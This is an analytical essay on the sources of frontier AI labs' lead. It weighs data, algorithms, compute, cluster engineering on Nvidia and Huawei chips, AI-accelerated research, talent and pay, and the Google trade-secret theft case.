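The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers cannot confirm or refute this. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text from one fixed collection, and a model trained on mathematics textbooks may score much higher on an exam without predicting ordinary web pages any better. They ran no experiments on training data, and they say their measure also misses instruction tuning, methods that keep training stable, and software that makes chips work faster. Their 88 percent is a share of the pre-training gains they counted, and they don't offer it as an explanation of why models have become more capable.

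Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer data and newer algorithms. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, with recipes running from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. It was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas the product is 44.

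Data probably matters less than this in large models. Small models have little capacity, so every useless page wastes some of it, while a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still benefit from its variety. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but became harmful once there was enough compute. Experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOP also don't measure how model research made huge runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the chips' memory. Patel and Han say this may have been the research's main achievement.

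In a rough breakdown of one case, better data contributed the most, though by a smaller margin. Andrej Karpathy's open-source model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author says he is no expert, splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for software fitted to the hardware and 8 for better data. He guessed these factors and chose them to fit the total.

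All of this evidence concerns published recipes and public text, so it can't show how much of a lead a frontier developer gets from its private data. It does weaken the argument that rapid gains in efficiency must come from many secret algorithms, because two old inventions, together with more compute and better text, could produce most of those gains.

### What it takes to find a method

Inventing the Transformer took very little hardware. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. At nanochat's price of about $3 an hour per H100, that would cost less than $100.

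Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, made the same kind of estimate for 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. A quarter required almost no training, because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently, but some of these needed many chips at once. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

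Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a limit on hardware. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, and about half with experiments that used no more compute than training GPT-2 did. He concludes that limits on compute, including export controls, would not slow algorithmic progress much by themselves.

Compute requirements are rising quickly, though. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the FLOP used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used across the whole catalog grew 2.1-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Even that is a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

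Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers chose to publish. They leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, everything that closed companies developed in secret, and all of post-training. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so some of the 36 innovations may have been possible to find with less compute than their inventors used.

The missing costs are probably much larger than the ones he counted. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on computing other than final training runs. Experiments were only part of that, but they still cost far more than a $100 replication of the Transformer paper.

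Much of the difference lies in the trial runs that weed out ideas that work only in small models. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, is quoted by Epoch AI as saying there are many such ideas. Other ideas help more in large models than in small ones. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the correction to the 2020 scaling advice saves only a factor of 1.2 in compute, which is easy to mistake for noise or poor tuning, and finding it took a series of large runs. Forethought points out that the benefit of a scale-dependent method is clearer in larger experiments, so a company with more chips needs less skill to recognize one.

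OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers have more experiments to run than they have chips for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, while the company's available compute also grew. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips.

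### When AI does the research

AI agents now do part of this work. OpenAI wrote about the subject again in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Some of the engineering skill that is hard to pass on in documents is therefore still hard to automate.

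The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But its estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how its researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

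Anthropic evidently thinks it has secrets worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That information may not be about algorithms, since METR also saw data on staffing, compute and unreleased models, but the redactions are evidence against the view that frontier developers have no valuable secrets.

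METR's 80 percent would seem to favor ideas over chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes it. Training compute is only part of what Anthropic uses, and if AI made its researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments as well. He uses a simple model of research:

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

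Labor here includes the work of AI agents. If labor and compute both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the increase in log terms. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 55 percent gives 44 percent for AI, which is consistent with Tadepalli's figure of less than half. However, he infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the exponents come from another forecaster's model.

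The equation also assumes that labor can partly replace compute. If it can't, a laboratory with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that this is uncertain because better researchers might design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones and learn more from small runs. Data improvements may be especially suitable for automation, because an agent can train a small model on each candidate dataset and compare the models' scores.

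*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argues that a company with a model that speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. It notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company was holding back another model with much stronger mathematical skills for several more months. If a company works at twice the usual pace for three months before releasing such a model, it gains three months on rivals that have nothing comparable. Once it sells access, the rivals speed up too, so its lead grows only as long as it keeps finishing new models and holding them back.

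A lead in automated research depends heavily on chips, even though it looks like a lead in ideas. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents at OpenAI's list prices. When people did all the research, a company with few chips could still compete by hiring brilliant staff. With agents, the same chips have to run both the researchers and their experiments. A rival that stole an unreleased model would gain a capable research assistant, but it could run only as many copies as its hardware allowed. Automated research therefore shifts the advantage toward chips, unless agents become so good at choosing experiments that they need very few. In that case, the weights of the best unreleased model would be a company's most valuable secret.

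## Engineering records: what it takes to run a large training cluster

A method that works on a few chips is of little use to a frontier developer until it also works on tens of thousands. The chips in a large training run have to exchange results every few seconds, and a fault in one can stop all the others. Technical reports from Meta, DeepSeek, Huawei and others describe how developers handle these problems. In one case, better software almost tripled the useful work the same chips did.

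### Utilization

Utilization is the number of useful operations a cluster performs divided by the number it could perform if every chip ran at its peak speed. Only operations the model's design requires count as useful, so repeating a lost calculation does not raise utilization.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30 percent utilization, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second, and a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations takes 23 days. At 45 percent, it performs 4.5 × 10¹⁸ per second and finishes in 15 days. To match that speed at 30 percent utilization, the developer would need 15,000 chips, or 50 percent more.

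DeepSeek has published enough figures to check its utilization. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, report that 2,048 H800 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day and that each token took about 250 billion operations:

(272.8 × 10⁹ × 250 × 10⁹) / (2,048 chips × 86,400 seconds) = 3.85 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second

This is 38.9 percent of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The figure rises to 43.7 percent if the count includes comparisons between each token and later ones, which the model does not use. It falls to about a fifth when measured against the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies therefore means little unless both calculate the figure in the same way.

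*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38 to 43 percent utilization when it trained the largest Llama 3 model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure of 55.2 percent for ByteDance, which trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 chips. Because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent, a developer that already gets 40 percent can fall behind a rival with better engineering by a factor of 2.5 at most. An advantage in the number of chips has no such limit, and a rival could have ten times as many.

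### Splitting a model across thousands of chips

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training also requires a more precise copy of each parameter and two running averages that guide its adjustment. Meta therefore divided the work in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among 8 chips.
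- Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers to 16 groups of chips, which work like stations on an assembly line.
- Data parallelism runs 128 copies of this arrangement on different text and combines their corrections to the weights.

Together they occupy 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. For long documents, Meta also split the text itself among chips and ran fewer copies.

Where each kind of split goes depends on the network. Chips that share a layer exchange data constantly, so Meta kept them inside one server, where the links are fastest. Copies of the model can tolerate more delay when exchanging data, so they can sit farther apart. Meta's network connected groups of 3,072 chips at full speed, but demand for bandwidth between groups could be seven times the supply.

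An assembly line also wastes time while it fills and empties. For a pipeline with P stages, M batches of text and V separate pieces of the model on each chip, the ratio of idle time to working time is:

idle time / working time = (P − 1) / (V × M)

With 16 stages, 16 batches and one piece per chip, the chips would idle for 15 minutes for every 16 minutes of work. Giving each chip eight smaller pieces instead would cut the idle time to less than two minutes, but the chips would have to pass data along more often. Meta published this formula, but a developer still has to find a combination of splits that suits its own model, memory and network. Meta built software to predict the speed and memory use of each combination.

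### Fitting the model to the chips

DeepSeek trained on H800 chips. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between H800s in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with export rules. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because that technique depends on those links. It also scheduled calculations so that chips could work on one batch while exchanging data for another.

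DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce traffic between servers. Each token in DeepSeek-V3 goes to 8 of 256 specialized subnetworks, or experts, which are spread over eight servers. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, it would have to cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which halves the maximum number of crossings, and used the faster links inside each server to pass the token on. Anyone who reads about this rule can copy it, but its value depends on the H800 system, where the links inside a server carry about four times as much data as those between servers.

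DeepSeek saved more time with low-precision arithmetic. An 8-bit number takes up half the memory of a 16-bit one, but its rounding errors are larger and can spoil training. To limit them, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. Before using the method for V3, it tested it on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and accuracy stayed within 0.25 percent of 16-bit training. DeepSeek also designed a new number format for traffic between chips and found it accurate, but dropped it because the conversion could add 50 to 100 percent overhead to communication.

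These methods only partly made up for the restrictions. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of each chip's processing units to communication, which left fewer for the model. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints."

Their paper ends with requests to chip makers, including more precision when adding up the products of 8-bit numbers and a separate processor for network traffic. Google designs both the Gemini models and the TPU chips that train them, so its model developers can ask for such changes before a chip exists. DeepSeek had to adapt its model to a chip that Nvidia had designed for other customers and then slowed down.

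### Failures and checkpoints

If each chip fails about once every T hours, a job on N chips fails about once every T/N hours. During 54 days of Llama 3 training on up to 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one interruption per chip every 50,700 hours, or almost six years. At the same rate, a server with 8 chips would run for about nine months between failures, a cluster of 1,000 chips for about two days, and a cluster of 100,000 chips for about half an hour.

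Most of the interruptions came from the chips. Of the 419 interruptions, 148 were caused by faulty processors, 72 by failures of high-bandwidth memory, 54 by software bugs and 35 by faults in network switches or cables. (Meta's table gives the share for faulty processors as 30.1 percent, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent.) Other problems slowed the job without stopping it. One slow chip could hold up thousands of others, and midday heat reduced the cluster's speed by 1 to 2 percent. When all the chips paused or resumed together, power use swung by tens of megawatts.

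After an interruption, a job restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else that training needs. On average, it loses half the interval between checkpoints, plus the time needed to find the fault and restart. Meta spent more than 90 percent of the period on useful training despite 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes of training on average. Automated systems handled all but three without significant help from staff. A cluster of 100,000 equally reliable chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and losing 17 minutes each time would waste at least a third of its time, so larger clusters need faster recovery.

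Reliability per chip varies widely. The table converts failure counts from four papers to a per-chip basis: *Unicron* (2024) for Alibaba Cloud, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) for the BLOOM and OPT models, *LLM360 K2* (2025) for the K2 model, and *TrainMover* (2024) for a 1,024-chip job at Meta.

| Training job | Chips | Reported interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
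|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, typical group | 128 | 1 to 7 a week | 3,100 to 21,500 |
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 chip failures a week | 32,000 to 65,000 |
| K2 | 480 | almost one a week | about 80,000 |
| OPT | 992 | over 40 in two weeks | about 8,000 |
| Meta, 1,024-chip job | 1,024 | one every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | one every 3.1 hours | 50,700 |

Developers count different things as interruptions, so the last column is only a rough guide, but Meta's own runs show a large improvement. Failures wasted 56 percent of the time in its OPT run on 992 chips. Two years later, it lost less than 10 percent on 16 times as many chips. Newer chips may explain part of the improvement, but automatic recovery was essential at that size. The K2 team could replace a broken server from a small reserve about once a week, but nobody can do that by hand every three hours for months. ByteDance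 has since done better than Meta, with 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 chips.

Silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, is harder to handle. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happens every week or two during Gemini training, so Google has the problem even though it designs its own chips. ByteDance's system checks for sudden fivefold jumps in the model's error or in the size of its corrections, but these appear only after the fault has affected training.

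### Training on Huawei's chips

Moving to unfamiliar chips tests how much of this skill carries over. Developers write kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip. For Nvidia chips, they use CUDA, a software platform with many years of shared tools and public code. Huawei's Ascend chips use a younger platform called CANN.

According to August 2025 press reports based on unnamed sources, DeepSeek tried to train a successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Huawei had more success. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how the company trained a model with close to a trillion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0 percent utilization, compared with 18.9 percent on 4,000 chips before its improvements. The number of tokens processed per second rose 2.4-fold. The extra chips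 account for a factor of 1.5 and higher utilization for a factor of 1.6, so engineering contributed slightly more than the additional hardware. For a smaller model, described in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei grouped the experts to spread work more evenly across Ascend chips, much as DeepSeek had fitted its routing to the H800.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is the most detailed record from outside Huawei. It describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Ascend 910C chips. Utilization was 11.67 percent with the published open-source recipe. The team raised it to 34.22 percent, which is equivalent to using 2.9 times as many chips at the original utilization.

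Part of the difficulty was that solutions for Nvidia clusters did not suit Huawei's Ascend system. The team considered a variant of the schedule that DeepSeek had used to overlap traffic between experts with calculation. But that traffic made up only 14.5 percent of communication time on Ascend, because Huawei's links between chips are fast, and the schedule needed more memory than the chips had. The team reduced other delays instead. It also found that the kernel for one step of V4's attention mechanism took 17 percent of all calculation time, though the arithmetic units it ran on were active for less than a tenth of that time. An AI agent helped rewrite such kernels, but the team notes that Ascend's unusual design is much harder for language models, which have learned from a large stock of public CUDA code. For now, automation may therefore help Nvidia's customers more than Huawei's.

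*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that the project, in which Huawei took part, used at least 1,000 chips. The project shows that Ascend clusters can update every parameter of a very large model, but not that DeepSeek could pre-train such a model on them, which would require keeping many more chips working together for weeks or months.

Chinese media reported in November that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) specifies pre-training, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as the target. The information comes from unnamed industry sources. If the plan succeeds, it will be the best evidence yet that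 a leading Chinese developer can train without Nvidia chips, and the chip utilization DeepSeek reaches will matter almost as much as the model's quality.

### Serving on Huawei's chips

Inference, or serving a finished model to users, does not change the model's weights. A developer can run many separate copies of the model, so a fault in one does not stop the others. DeepSeek's models have run on Ascend chips on a large scale since early 2025.

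In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on the newer Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During two hours of live traffic, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first word of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Caching, or reusing earlier calculations, explains much of the short wait. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that 97.2 percent of the input came from the cache, leaving fewer than 3,000 new tokens to process in an average request. The speeds are good enough for a commercial service, but they aren't enough to work out how many chips DeepSeek needs to provide it.

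Customers with less expertise have had a harder time. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes an attempt to serve two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 16 older Ascend 910 chips. Huawei's adaptation of a popular serving program needed twelve patches before it worked correctly. Some faults corrupted the output without causing a crash. Others appeared only under real traffic, so Yu had another program check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous request streams and fell with more. Both versions eventually worked, and Yu concludes that engineering effort cost more than the hardware.

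Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, nevertheless call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed." They examined the Ascend 950 and software that DeepSeek's own engineers had written for it, whereas Yu used an older chip, one server and an early version of the adapted program, and chose models that strain its least-tested features. Huawei's platform is probably mature enough for a customer that can write its own kernels, but still well behind CUDA for one that expects standard software to work. DeepSeek's releases should narrow that gap for serving models.

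These difficulties are not unique to Huawei. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes similar work on an older American chip, which must unpack the model's 4-bit weights before using them. Much of CUDA's advantage is that developers design and test their models on Nvidia chips first, so the owners of other chips have to adapt the models afterward.

### What outsiders can copy

Much of this knowledge is now public. A newcomer can read how Meta split Llama 3 across its chips and download DeepSeek's code for 8-bit arithmetic, for communication between a model's expert subnetworks, and for serving models on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. But an expert told 科技日报 that DeepSeek had not released all the components that share cached results between machines and balance traffic among copies of the model.

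Newcomers can start from published code, but they have to learn the rest by running their own machines. The Shenzhen team began with a public recipe and still had to find almost two-thirds of its final performance by measuring where its chips lost time. Developers can improve quickly with experience. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares a run of a 104-billion-parameter model, which lost a lot of work to failures, with a run of a 123-billion-parameter model a month later. The second run was much steadier, after the developers had improved their software and saved checkpoints more often. But a company needs a large cluster to get this experience, and new hardware brings its own faults. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of Spanish models, says defective chips were more likely because the training cluster was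 brand new.

The published record probably makes the work look easier than it is. Developers write reports about models they release, so failed or abandoned runs rarely appear. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, for example, became known through the press. Huawei also has an interest in showing that its chips can train large models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose lead is in dispute, rarely publish comparable details. The largest cluster with a detailed public failure log is Meta's, with 16,384 chips, and OpenAI probably used more than twice as many for GPT-4.5. Much of what developers have learned about the largest clusters is therefore still private.

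Even frank reports can leave out the chip time lost to mistakes. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, 2,048 chips would need 2.67 million chip-hours to process V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens without interruption. DeepSeek's published figure for pre-training is 2.66 million. Either the run lost almost no time or the figure excludes the time it lost, and a newcomer that budgets for that many hours will probably run out before its model is finished.

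## What insiders say, what companies pay for and what has been stolen

Much about the largest training runs is private, so the people who work on them are an obvious source on what keeps their companies ahead. But they disagree, and many of them benefit if others believe their answer. Salaries, recruitment and thefts also provide evidence, because they show what people will pay for or risk prison to get.

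### A $100 million secret

The best-known statement supporting the view that secret algorithms explain the lead comes from Amodei. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code." He was sure people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

He made the remark while listing what Anthropic wanted from the US government, including more help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress how much there was to steal. He gave no example and didn't say whether $100 million was the cost of finding such a secret, the cost of the computing it saved or the price a rival would pay.

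If he meant the computing the secret saved, its efficiency gain could be quite small. A method with a compute efficiency gain of g saves a fraction 1 − 1/g of the cost of reaching a given performance. Saving $100 million on a $1 billion training run therefore requires a gain of only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 22 such secrets to catch up, even if their gains multiplied fully, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they would not. A few lines of code can thus save a company $100 million and still explain little of its lead.

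At the same event, Amodei put more weight on chips. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of a given level of intelligence about fourfold a year, while companies raised their spending about tenfold. He argued that a developer with more chips gets a better model however good the methods become, and he called export controls the most important policy for US national security. Stronger secrecy and tighter chip controls would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. He was also loose with his figures, saying that DeepSeek's chip count was "roughly on par" with that of US companies and, a little later, that it had relatively little compute.

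He later said on Cheeky Pint that simple ideas soon reach competitors. This is consistent with his claim about valuable secrets, because a secret worth $100 million may keep its value for only a few months.

Former employees have a narrower view of the companies' work. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than much larger clusters. At OpenAI, he had worked on controlling future AI systems, not on training the company's largest models. He has since started an investment fund that bets on AI, so he too gains if others share his expectations.

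### What an employee knows that an outsider doesn't

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote the essay arguing that AI companies have little secret sauce. His median guess is that what employees learn by working at a frontier developer is as useful as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, though he didn't survey them systematically.

He ranked algorithms and model design as the least important kind of inside knowledge, behind safety practices and the abilities of unreleased models. But he was judging what would help him make AI safer. He notes that no published change in model design since GPT-1 matters much for understanding whether a model will pursue the wrong goals. A competitor, though, would care a great deal about a change that halved its training costs. So the ranking is weak evidence about what keeps a company ahead, and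 the 2.5 months are not an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up.

One secret that Redwood Research does count as important is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. The rule saves a great deal of compute in large training runs, yet a person could explain it in a sentence, as Amodei described. But at least three companies knew it at the same time, so it gave them more of an advantage over outsiders than over each other.

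Another is the reinforcement learning method behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept the method secret for about ten months before releasing o1 in September 2024. Shlegeris had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it. If so, OpenAI itself did not know how large its lead was.

Shlegeris is an outsider, but researchers sometimes volunteer what look to him like important leaks, and he often hears about one company from friends at another. Employees see only some of what their own company does. He guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't. He expects the knowledge gap between insiders and outsiders to widen if AI speeds up research enough for a leading company to delay its releases.

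### From "no moat" to GPT-4.5

In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. Hobbyists had begun adapting LLaMA, a model whose weights had leaked from Meta, for a few hundred dollars or less. The engineer argued that Google had no secret technical advantage and could not keep its technology private, because its researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

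The Google engineer was largely right that methods would spread, but wrong that small, cheap models would erase the leaders' advantage. The first open-weight model that broadly matched GPT-4 was the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. Meta had trained it on more than 16,000 H100s. The hobbyists had started from weights that Meta had used its own compute to train. Google had more chips than almost anyone, and it remained a frontier developer even though the engineer thought it had no secrets that could protect it.

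OpenAI staff gave a more detailed account in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a video the company released in April 2025. GPT-4.5 had taken about two years and much of the company's effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could now rebuild GPT-4. Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training, thought five to ten people would be enough.

Those five to ten people would have OpenAI's code, data and clusters, along with everything their colleagues had fixed since GPT-4. A newcomer would have to build or buy all of this first. Some of the fixes were very ordinary. During the GPT-4.5 run, several seemingly unrelated faults came from one bug in a standard function for adding numbers. Paino's estimate is therefore better evidence of how a company's tools preserve its engineering knowledge than of how easily another company could copy GPT-4.

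Daniel Selsam, who worked on data and algorithms for GPT-4.5, said that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. Suppose a developer has ten ideas, exactly one of which works, and testing each at a useful scale costs $20 million. Trying them in random order will take 5.5 tests on average and cost $110 million. A rival that learns which idea worked can test just that one for $20 million. If it learns only that one of the ten worked, it may still need several tests, but it has a good reason to continue after the first few fail.

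A company gives away this last kind of information whenever it announces a better model, no matter how well it guards the method. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it. It cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, with little public information. Running an imitation still takes chips, though, and the leader keeps working in the meantime.

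### Pay and recruitment

Frontier developers pay their researchers very well. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, which comes to about $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China, the American salaries are about twice as high.

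A company that offers a high salary may be buying an idea the recruit already has, skill at running experiments, or ideas the recruit hasn't had yet, and the salary doesn't show which. A large computing budget also makes good people more valuable. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research computing at $5 billion in 2024, so an employee who made that computing 2 percent more productive would have been worth $100 million a year. Companies could therefore pay enormous sums for talent even if chips explained most of their lead.

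Meta tested how much a rich company can gain by hiring. In June 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many users, it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this, saying that only a few leaders received offers that large and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. Altman had an interest in making Meta look desperate, while Meta had reason to hold down other recruits' demands.

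The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta reported that its rebuilt training methods could match the performance of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, with less than a tenth of the compute. This large gain in under a year suggests that a company with plenty of chips can still fall behind because of its methods and data. But Meta chose the comparison, and Llama 4 was a weak starting point. Meta also changed its model design, training methods and data together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from secrets that recruits brought. By December 2026, the hiring drive had not put Meta ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

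Companies also compete for people who build clusters. *Wired* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had hired xAI's head of infrastructure engineering, Uday Ruddarraju, and his colleague Mike Dalton. Both had worked on Colossus, xAI's cluster of about 200,000 chips. Fewer pay figures are public for such staff than for researchers, but one appears in a criminal case. In June 2022, the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered a Google infrastructure engineer 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock, to become its chief technology officer. That monthly salary matches the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for junior researchers at DeepSeek four years later.

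### Google's chip and data center files

The engineer was Linwei Ding, who had joined Google in 2019 to write software that makes GPUs, the chips most AI developers use, work efficiently in its data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022, less than a month before Rongshu's offer. He pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. By May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing AI clusters.

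Prosecutors divided the trade secrets into seven categories, which cover Google's own TPU chips, its GPU systems, and the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines:

| Category | What the files described |
|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, internal specifications and implementation details for the main parts of the TPU |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems |
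| 3 | Software that manages each TPU, lets TPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | Software that lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 6 | Design of a component of the SmartNIC's chip |
| 7 | Software for high-speed and cloud networking on the SmartNIC |

Counts of the material differ by source. Prosecutors said Ding transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that 105 documents were said to contain trade secrets. The government's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to this smaller set.

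A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Most of the evidence about Chinese state entities dated from the autumn of 2023, months after Ding copied the files. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

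On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. In October, the United States sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). A MiraclePlus affiliate had taken a 7 percent stake in Zhisuan.

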